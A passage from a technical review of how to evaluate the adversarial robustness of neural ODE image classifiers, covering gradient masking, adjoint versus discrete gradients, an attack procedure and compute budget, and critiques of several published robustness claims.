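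Saturation would also have to explain why PGD broke the fixed-step models completely. It could if those models had smaller logit margins, but Huang and colleagues did not report them. They trained the fixed-step and adaptive models separately, so the models differ in their weights as well as their solvers. The fixed-step solvers also took a single step of size 1, which makes the Euler version equivalent to a residual block. The models therefore differ in the depth of their computation as well as in their step-size rule.

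The adjoint may also be a cause, because the paper doesn't say which gradient PGD followed. The README for Huang and colleagues' code lists torchdiffeq 0.0.1, ten solvers and the attack commands, but doesn't name a gradient method either. The model files would show which method was used, since they must call either odeint or odeint_adjoint. An adjoint would probably not be the whole explanation, for two reasons. First, if the attack used one, it presumably did so on the fixed-step models too, and still cut their accuracy to 0% despite their very coarse steps. Second, the blocks were designed to preserve length rather than contract, so they should amplify reconstruction errors less than a model like SODEF, although a tolerance of 0.1 allows large initial errors.

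False robustness is a well-supported diagnosis, but its cause is still unsettled. Saturation best fits the CW and SPSA results, but no direct measurement supports it.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A controlled test would take one trained model and keep its weights, deployed solver, test images, starting points, attack step size and number of iterations fixed. It would then run PGD four times, with the backsolve adjoint and the discrete gradient, each under cross-entropy and under a margin loss. Every perturbed image would go through the full deployed solver to decide whether the attack succeeded. The pattern of results points to the cause:

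| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The discrete gradient lowers accuracy under both losses | adjoint error |
| The margin loss lowers accuracy with both gradients | saturation |
| Accuracy falls only with the discrete gradient and the margin loss together | both |
| Accuracy stays high in all four runs, but a gradient-free attack succeeds | a fault shared by both gradients, or a correct gradient that is uninformative beyond a tiny neighborhood |
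| Accuracy stays high under every attack | no sign of masking, though a stronger attack may exist |

Lee and Kim compared gradients on the probability flow ODE using the same loss. Huang and colleagues changed the loss and apparently kept the same gradient, but their CW attack also searched differently from PGD. Attacks should be compared here at equal numbers of iterations, because equal computing time would allow more updates with the gradient that is faster to compute.

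Two more runs on the same adaptive model can test the step-size explanation. One holds the accepted steps constant in the backward pass, and the other includes the derivatives of the step-size rule. If only the second succeeds under cross-entropy, the attack was failing because its gradient omitted those derivatives.

A fair comparison of fixed and adaptive solvers also needs the same weights for both. An evaluator could train one model with fine steps, since Ott and colleagues found that such a model's predictions carry over to other accurate solvers. The evaluator could then attack it once with fixed fine steps and once with an adaptive solver at a tight tolerance. If PGD succeeded only against the fixed-step version, adaptive stepping would be the cause, since both versions would have the same weights and nearly the same outputs.

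## Running a sound evaluation and judging a published one

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if it was strong and targeted the computation the model uses to make predictions. The procedure below assumes a white-box attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε.

### The procedure

1. Fix the deployed solver before attacking. Record the method, both tolerances, the limits on step size, the end time T and the precision. Some models train with a looser tolerance than they predict with, and the attack should use the prediction setting. If the images in a batch share their steps, fix the batch size too, and state whether the attacker controls one image or the whole batch.
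2. Score every candidate image with that solver. The forward solve at the start of each gradient computation already does this, as long as it runs the full step-size search. Only the last candidate needs an extra forward solve.
3. Follow the discrete gradient of the accepted steps, and record the steps again after each update. Check the gradient against finite differences on several images, both clean and partly attacked. If the tolerance is loose, also try a gradient that includes the step-size rule.
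4. Use a margin loss, then repeat the attack with cross-entropy. First make sure that the outputs in the margin are ordinary logits, because a margin between outputs that flatten out can saturate too.
5. Set the number of iterations by convergence. The steps together should cover at least 2ε, the distance from one edge of a pixel's allowed range to the other. Double the iterations until accuracy stops falling, and add random restarts until another one breaks almost no new images.
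6. If the solver settings are random, average the gradient over several draws and score the final image on fresh ones. The attacker knows the distribution of the settings but not the draw that the classifier will use.
7. Add a transfer attack from a classifier without the ODE layer, and a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack. For the transfer, keep the highest-loss perturbation of every image, even if it didn't fool the source classifier.
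8. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

A sound evaluation runs several kinds of attack because none is best against every defense. Croce and colleagues tested nine defenses that do extra computation at prediction time, including SODEF. The label-only attack RayS reduced one defense's accuracy from a reported 79.2% to 66.6%. A self-tuning PGD attack, averaged over the defense's randomness, reduced another's from 69.71% to 33.7%. The published figures were too high for all nine defenses, and four were less robust than the static classifiers they were built on.

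Counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it can give a much lower accuracy than any single attack does. Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly and each of two attacks breaks 40 of them, with 25 in common. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they break 55 images and leave 45%. Averaging the two accuracies would give 60%, and adding a third attack that breaks no images would raise the average to 73%.

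A published evaluation should give readers enough detail to judge or repeat it:

- the solver settings, the batch rule, the library version and the exact function that computed the attack gradient
- the results of the gradient check, with the number of images and points tested
- the loss, step size, iterations, restarts and random draws of each attack, with accuracy at several iteration counts
- accuracy under each attack and under all of them together, with the number of images
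- the same figures for the classifier without its ODE layer
- the number of images on which the solver failed or the gradient was undefined

Skipped images are easy to overlook. If the backward pass returns an undefined value for an image and the attack code skips it, the evaluation counts that image as robust even though it was never attacked.

### When an adjoint or surrogate gradient is acceptable

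An evaluator can use any gradient to show that a model is not robust, but to claim that it is robust, they need evidence about the images that the model still classified correctly under attack.

For an adjoint attack, the best evidence comes from attacking a random sample of the surviving images again with the discrete gradient, using the same loss, step size and number of iterations. If the second attack breaks none of 300 images, with 95% confidence it would break fewer than about 1% of all the survivors. If it breaks none of 30, the bound is about 10%. The evaluator can also compare the two gradients directly, using the size-weighted share of wrong signs. This comparison should cover points along the attack on surviving images, since an inaccurate gradient may be the reason they survived.

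When the solver is black-box software, an evaluator can't compare the adjoint gradient with the discrete gradient. They can still check the adjoint gradient in a few directions with finite differences, but the rest of the evidence has to come from gradient-free attacks. A robustness claim supported this way is weaker than one that includes the comparison.

A surrogate gradient needs the same test on the inputs that survive the attack, plus a comparison with finer surrogates. On DiffPure, stopping at Lee and Kim's four-step surrogate would have overstated robustness by 16 points. A surrogate is reasonable once refining it further no longer lowers accuracy under attack.

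### A compute budget

Let the solver evaluate f s times per step, accept N steps and make m attempts per accepted step. With one replay of each accepted step, as in ACA, one gradient costs sN(m + 2) evaluations of f, counting a backward pass through f as one. An attack with K iterations and R runs therefore costs about

R · K · s · N · (m + 2)

evaluations per image. In the earlier memory example, with 100 accepted steps and 20 rejected, one gradient costs 1,920 evaluations.

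Suppose two of the ten layers in f are 3 × 3 convolutions with 64 input and 64 output channels, and these two take nearly all the computing time. On a 32 × 32 feature map, each convolution needs 64 · 64 · 9 · 1,024, or about 38 million, multiplications and as many additions. One evaluation of f then takes about 0.15 billion operations, and one gradient takes about 290 billion.

Now take 100 iterations, five random starts and two losses, which makes ten runs. The table gives the cost on a GPU that sustains 20 trillion operations per second, assuming that half of 1,000 images survive PGD and go on to the other attacks:

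| Attack | Evaluations of f per image | Images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten runs of 100 iterations | 1.93 million | 1,000 | 4.0 hours |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 3.6 million | 500 | 3.8 hours |
| Scoring three transferred perturbations | 2,160 | 500 | 8 seconds |

The whole evaluation takes about eight hours. Square Attack takes almost twice as much compute per image as all ten PGD runs combined, because each query needs a full forward solve of 720 evaluations. It therefore makes sense to run it last, and only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to fool. But if the classifier shares steps across a batch, the evaluator has to keep the batches intact and run Square Attack on all 1,000 images.

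The backsolve adjoint would save no time here. If its backward solve also makes 120 attempts, and each evaluation in that solve needs a forward and a backward pass through f, one gradient takes 720 + 1,440 = 2,160 evaluations, 12% more than the discrete gradient. It would use less memory, but ACA uses 40 MiB per image, so a batch of 500 already fits in 20 GiB.

If the solver settings are randomized, averaging over 20 draws lengthens the PGD attack from four hours to about 81. An evaluator without that much compute time should reduce the number of images before the number of iterations or draws. Using 200 images instead of 1,000 raises the standard error of an accuracy near 50% from 1.6 to 3.5 points. That error is equally likely to go in either direction, whereas stopping the attack early always makes the model look more robust.

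### When the attacker's solver differs from the deployed one

An adaptive solver's tolerance can change after training, which has led some researchers to treat it as a defense. Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, trained networks with Dormand-Prince at a tolerance of 10⁻³ and ran PGD at several tolerances, with at most ten iterations. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a model that did nearly all its processing in one ODE layer. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack broke within an ℓ∞ limit:

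| Model and tolerance | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| ODE model, 10⁻⁴ | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| ODE model, 10⁻² | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| ODE model, 1 | 28% | 81% | 97% |

Loosening the solver tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 1 raised the error rate on unperturbed images only from 9.1% to 11.3%. Carrara and colleagues suggest that a less precise solve blurs the decision boundaries and weakens the perturbation. The attack gradient may also have become less accurate as the steps became coarser. Ten iterations of PGD aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and at ε = 0.05 the attack still succeeded on almost every image.

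*Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization* (2021) used the CW attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works and sets no fixed limit on its size. When the attack and the classifier used the same tolerance, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image at every tolerance, although it needed larger perturbations at loose tolerances. On MNIST, its success rate fell from 99.7% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ to 69.7% at a tolerance of 1.

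The attack behind the MNIST result was weak, since the earlier paper reports a stronger one. The two papers give identical error rates for the ODE model at each tolerance, so they apparently tested the same network. In the earlier paper, PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.3 succeeded on 96% of MNIST images at a tolerance of 1. Adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly every image, and an attack with no such limit should have found at least as many. CW ran for at most 100 iterations in each of five searches, which was probably too few.

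Carrara and colleagues then constructed CW examples at a solver tolerance of 10⁻³ and classified each one at 20 tolerances drawn at random between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 adversarial examples was lowest near 10⁻³ and reached about 60% near 10⁻¹, while accuracy on clean images stayed around 90%.

An attack that stops as soon as it succeeds leaves the image just across the decision boundary, as with the AutoAttack images transferred to SODEF, and a small change in the output can undo the attack. Loosening the tolerance changes the output more than tightening it does, because a solve at 10⁻⁵ differs from one at 10⁻³ by roughly the small error of the latter, whereas a solve at 10⁻¹ can have a much larger error. That explains why accuracy rose more when the tolerance was loosened. Carrara and colleagues interpret this rise as a general gain in robustness.

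Carrara and colleagues turned the effect into a detector that classifies each image at several random tolerances and rejects it if too few of the answers agree. With 20 draws that all had to agree, it accepted 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 15% of the adversarial ones. But the attacker in this test didn't know about the detector. They expect that an informed attacker would need a large budget to cover the whole range of tolerances, and they leave that attack to future work.

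The attack may need less compute than evaluators expect, because solves at tight tolerances give nearly the same result, so one can represent the rest, and solves at loose tolerances take few steps. An informed attacker could compute discrete gradients at tolerances of perhaps 10⁻¹, 10⁻² and 10⁻³, and increase the smallest of the three margins until all three solves confidently give the same wrong class. The evaluator would then test the image on fresh random tolerances and count a success only if the detector accepts the image. Croce and colleagues sometimes fix a defense's random seed to check whether its apparent robustness comes from randomness, and fixing the list of tolerances would serve the same purpose here.

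An attack that uses its whole perturbation budget depends much less on the solver. In the MALI paper, Zhuang and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with FGSM, computing the gradient with one solver and classifying the result with another. Accuracy without an attack was about 70%. With ε = 1/255 it was:

| Solver for the attack gradient | Leapfrog | Heun-Euler | RK23 | Dormand-Prince |
|---|---|---|---|---|
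| Leapfrog | 14.69% | 14.72% | 14.77% | 15.71% |
| Heun-Euler | 14.77% | 14.75% | 14.80% | 15.74% |
| RK23 | 14.82% | 14.77% | 14.79% | 15.69% |
| Dormand-Prince | 14.82% | 14.78% | 14.79% | 15.15% |

The columns show the solver that classified the perturbed image. Computing the gradient with a different solver weakened the attack by at most 0.6 percentage points, when Dormand-Prince made the predictions. With ε = 2/255, all 16 accuracies were between 10.38% and 10.78%. The model's clean accuracy was also nearly the same under all four solvers at tight enough settings, which helps explain why the attacks transferred easily between them.

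Zhuang and colleagues also conclude that the neural ODE is more robust than a comparable residual network, which scored 13.02% at the smaller ε and 9.57% at the larger. The neural ODE scored 1.7 to 2.7 points higher at the smaller ε and about one point higher at the larger. FGSM's single step made the model misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly. An attack with more steps could easily remove or reverse such a small difference.

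Attacking through a different solver is a useful way to find extra candidate adversarial examples, but the main attack should still use the deployed solver. Even if two solvers agree on one model, they may not agree on another with looser tolerances or coarser steps.

### Recent robustness claims

Surveys repeat the claims made for new methods of making neural ODEs robust. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026), for example, says that a penalty based on barrier functions improves adversarial robustness across several data sets. To judge such a claim, a reader has to check the attacks used in the original evaluation.

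The evidence varies widely across three recent papers. Zakwan and colleagues use the contraction penalty described at the start. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) proposes Zubov-Net, which tries to make each class's decision region match the set of states that flow to that class's equilibrium. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) uses a penalty on the rate at which nearby inputs move apart.

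| | Zakwan and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Kuehn and Wöhrer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | one convolution in the ODE | ResNet-18 features, two-layer ODE | two-dimensional ODEs |
| Data | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 and three other image sets | two interleaved half-moons |
| Solver | 10 Euler steps, T = 0.1 | Dormand-Prince, tolerance 10⁻³, T = 1 | 100 Euler steps, T = 10 |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, transfer | five white-box attacks, transfer, Square Attack, AutoAttack | none |
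| Attack gradient | not stated | not stated | none |
| Headline result | 66% under PGD, against 36% without the penalty (MNIST, ε = 0.03) | 57.12% averaged over white-box attacks (CIFAR-10) | wider band of low confidence between the classes |

#### The contraction penalty

Zakwan and colleagues don't say which gradient their attack uses, but there is little reason to doubt it. They train the model as a network of ten Euler layers, and the simplest way to attack it is to backpropagate through them. Even a backsolve adjoint would probably have worked. The target contraction rate is ρ = 2, which by their definition shrinks a disturbance to 82% of its size over T = 0.1. The matrix condition in their penalty guarantees only half that rate, which shrinks it to 90%. A backward solve would amplify an error a thousandfold over that time only if the trained model's contraction rate were about 69.

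The strength of the attack is less certain, because the paper doesn't report the number of PGD iterations or include a gradient-free attack. The penalized model kept 68% accuracy under FGSM and 66% under PGD, so the extra iterations lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. The loss may be nearly linear over such a small range, or PGD may have stopped early.

The comparison between the two models still suggests that the penalty helps. It averages ten training runs of each, and the 30-point gap is large compared with the standard deviations of 4 and 11 points. But a stronger attack might lower the 66% figure, and ε = 0.03 is a tenth of the largest limit that Carrara and colleagues used on MNIST. The penalized model is also far from robust. On Fashion-MNIST at the same ε, its accuracy fell from 88% to 26%, compared with 11% for the plain model.

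#### Zubov-Net

Zubov-Net learns a function Vᵢ for each class that is zero at that class's equilibrium and positive elsewhere. It converts this to Wᵢ = 1 − e^(−Vᵢ) and predicts the class with the smallest Wᵢ. Training pushes the ODE to lower the correct class's function along the path and keeps the regions of different classes apart.

The white-box attacks in the headline average were weak, and the evidence doesn't depend on the ODE. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies for Zubov-Net and for a plain ResNet-18 that had no adversarial training:

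| Attack | ε | ResNet-18 | Zubov-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 8/255 | 39.66% | 56.83% |
| PGD, ten steps | 8/255 | 52.48% | 59.94% |
| PGD, ten steps | 16/255 | 51.97% | 59.37% |
| Jitter, ten steps | 16/255 | 6.90% | 37.78% |

On both models, ten steps of PGD did worse than one step of FGSM, and doubling ε hardly helped. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns as signs of a failing attack. Since ResNet-18 has no solver to differentiate, an adjoint can't be responsible. Jitter, which used a different loss but the same number of steps, succeeded on most of the images where PGD had failed, so saturation of the cross-entropy loss is a likely cause.

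The attack's step size may have contributed. Ten steps of ε/8 cover 1.25ε, but a pixel that starts at one edge of its range needs to move 2ε to reach the other. If PGD starts from uniformly random values, more than a third of the pixels can't reach the edge they should move toward, even when every step goes in the right direction.

Luo and colleagues also ran stronger tests. With ε = 16/255, Zubov-Net's accuracy was 24.91% under Square Attack, 23.11% under transferred examples and 6.84% under AutoAttack. Two other stability-based neural ODEs scored 3.31% and 4.32% under AutoAttack. A reader who knows only the 57.12% average would badly overestimate this model's robustness at that limit, because the average weights weak and strong attacks equally.

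The AutoAttack result also shows that the undisclosed gradient was useful. Accuracy was 18 points higher under Square Attack alone, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, than under the full set of attacks. There is also no sign that the gradient deteriorates over longer solves, whereas in SODEF it seemed to. When Luo and colleagues raised T from 1 to 10, average accuracy under noise and attacks changed only from 67.05% to 67.68%. A more accurate gradient might still lower accuracy under AutoAttack, but not by much, because it is already low.

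Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES training gave 25.81% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best of three conventional adversarially trained models reached 25.13%. This 0.7-point difference could easily come from variation between training runs. The choice of gradient also matters most here, because a slightly stronger attack on the ODE could reverse the order. Rerunning AutoAttack with a confirmed discrete gradient would help show whether Zubov-Net adds anything to adversarial training.

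A new attack should also avoid using Zubov-Net's own logits, which are ln(1/Wᵢ − α) for a constant α. If Vⱼ = 20 for a wrong class, Wⱼ rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and its derivative with respect to Vⱼ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient then gives a direction away from the correct class's equilibrium but almost no information about how to approach another one. The predicted class is the one with the smallest V, so an attacker can instead maximize the correct class's V minus the smallest of the others. This loss leads to the same decisions and avoids the near-zero derivative.

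Luo and colleagues also prove a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the answer cannot change. The proof requires one of the training losses to be exactly zero everywhere in the region. In training, that loss settled at about 0.03 at sampled points, so the certificate doesn't cover the trained network.

#### Suppressing Lyapunov exponents

Kuehn and Wöhrer measure sensitivity with the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent,

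λ = (1/t) ln ‖∂z(t)/∂z(0)‖,

which is the average exponential rate at which the most sensitive direction grows up to time t. They found that high values of λ trace the decision boundary, because the ODE separates the classes by pushing nearby points apart there. Their penalty reduces λ in the early part of the solve until it reaches 0.05. In one example the penalty covers the first two time units, so it has no further effect once small changes grow by at most e^(0.05 · 2), or about 11%. It therefore doesn't push the model toward the strong contraction that makes gradients hard to compute.

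The robustness claim rests on plots in which the band of low-confidence inputs between the two classes becomes wider. A wider band doesn't necessarily make adversarial examples harder to find. For example, a one-dimensional classifier with confidence 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) has confidence within 0.1 of one half when |x| < 0.41/k, so halving k doubles the width of the band. But the boundary stays at x = 0, so every input is as close to it as before.

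Kuehn and Wöhrer saw something similar when they applied the penalty to the whole solve. The exponents fell almost everywhere, but the decision regions barely changed because the final linear layer compensated. They suggest that a wide band could help a system detect attacks. Detection would be a separate defense, and testing it would require an attacker who tries to push inputs all the way through the band.

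Because the inputs are two-dimensional, an evaluator can test the claim almost exhaustively without gradients. A disc of radius 0.1 around a data point contains about 314 points of a grid with spacing 0.01, so checking all of them for 4,000 data points takes about 1.3 million solves of a very small network. Comparing the share of data points with a misclassified grid point in their disc, with and without the penalty, would show directly whether the penalty makes these models more robust.
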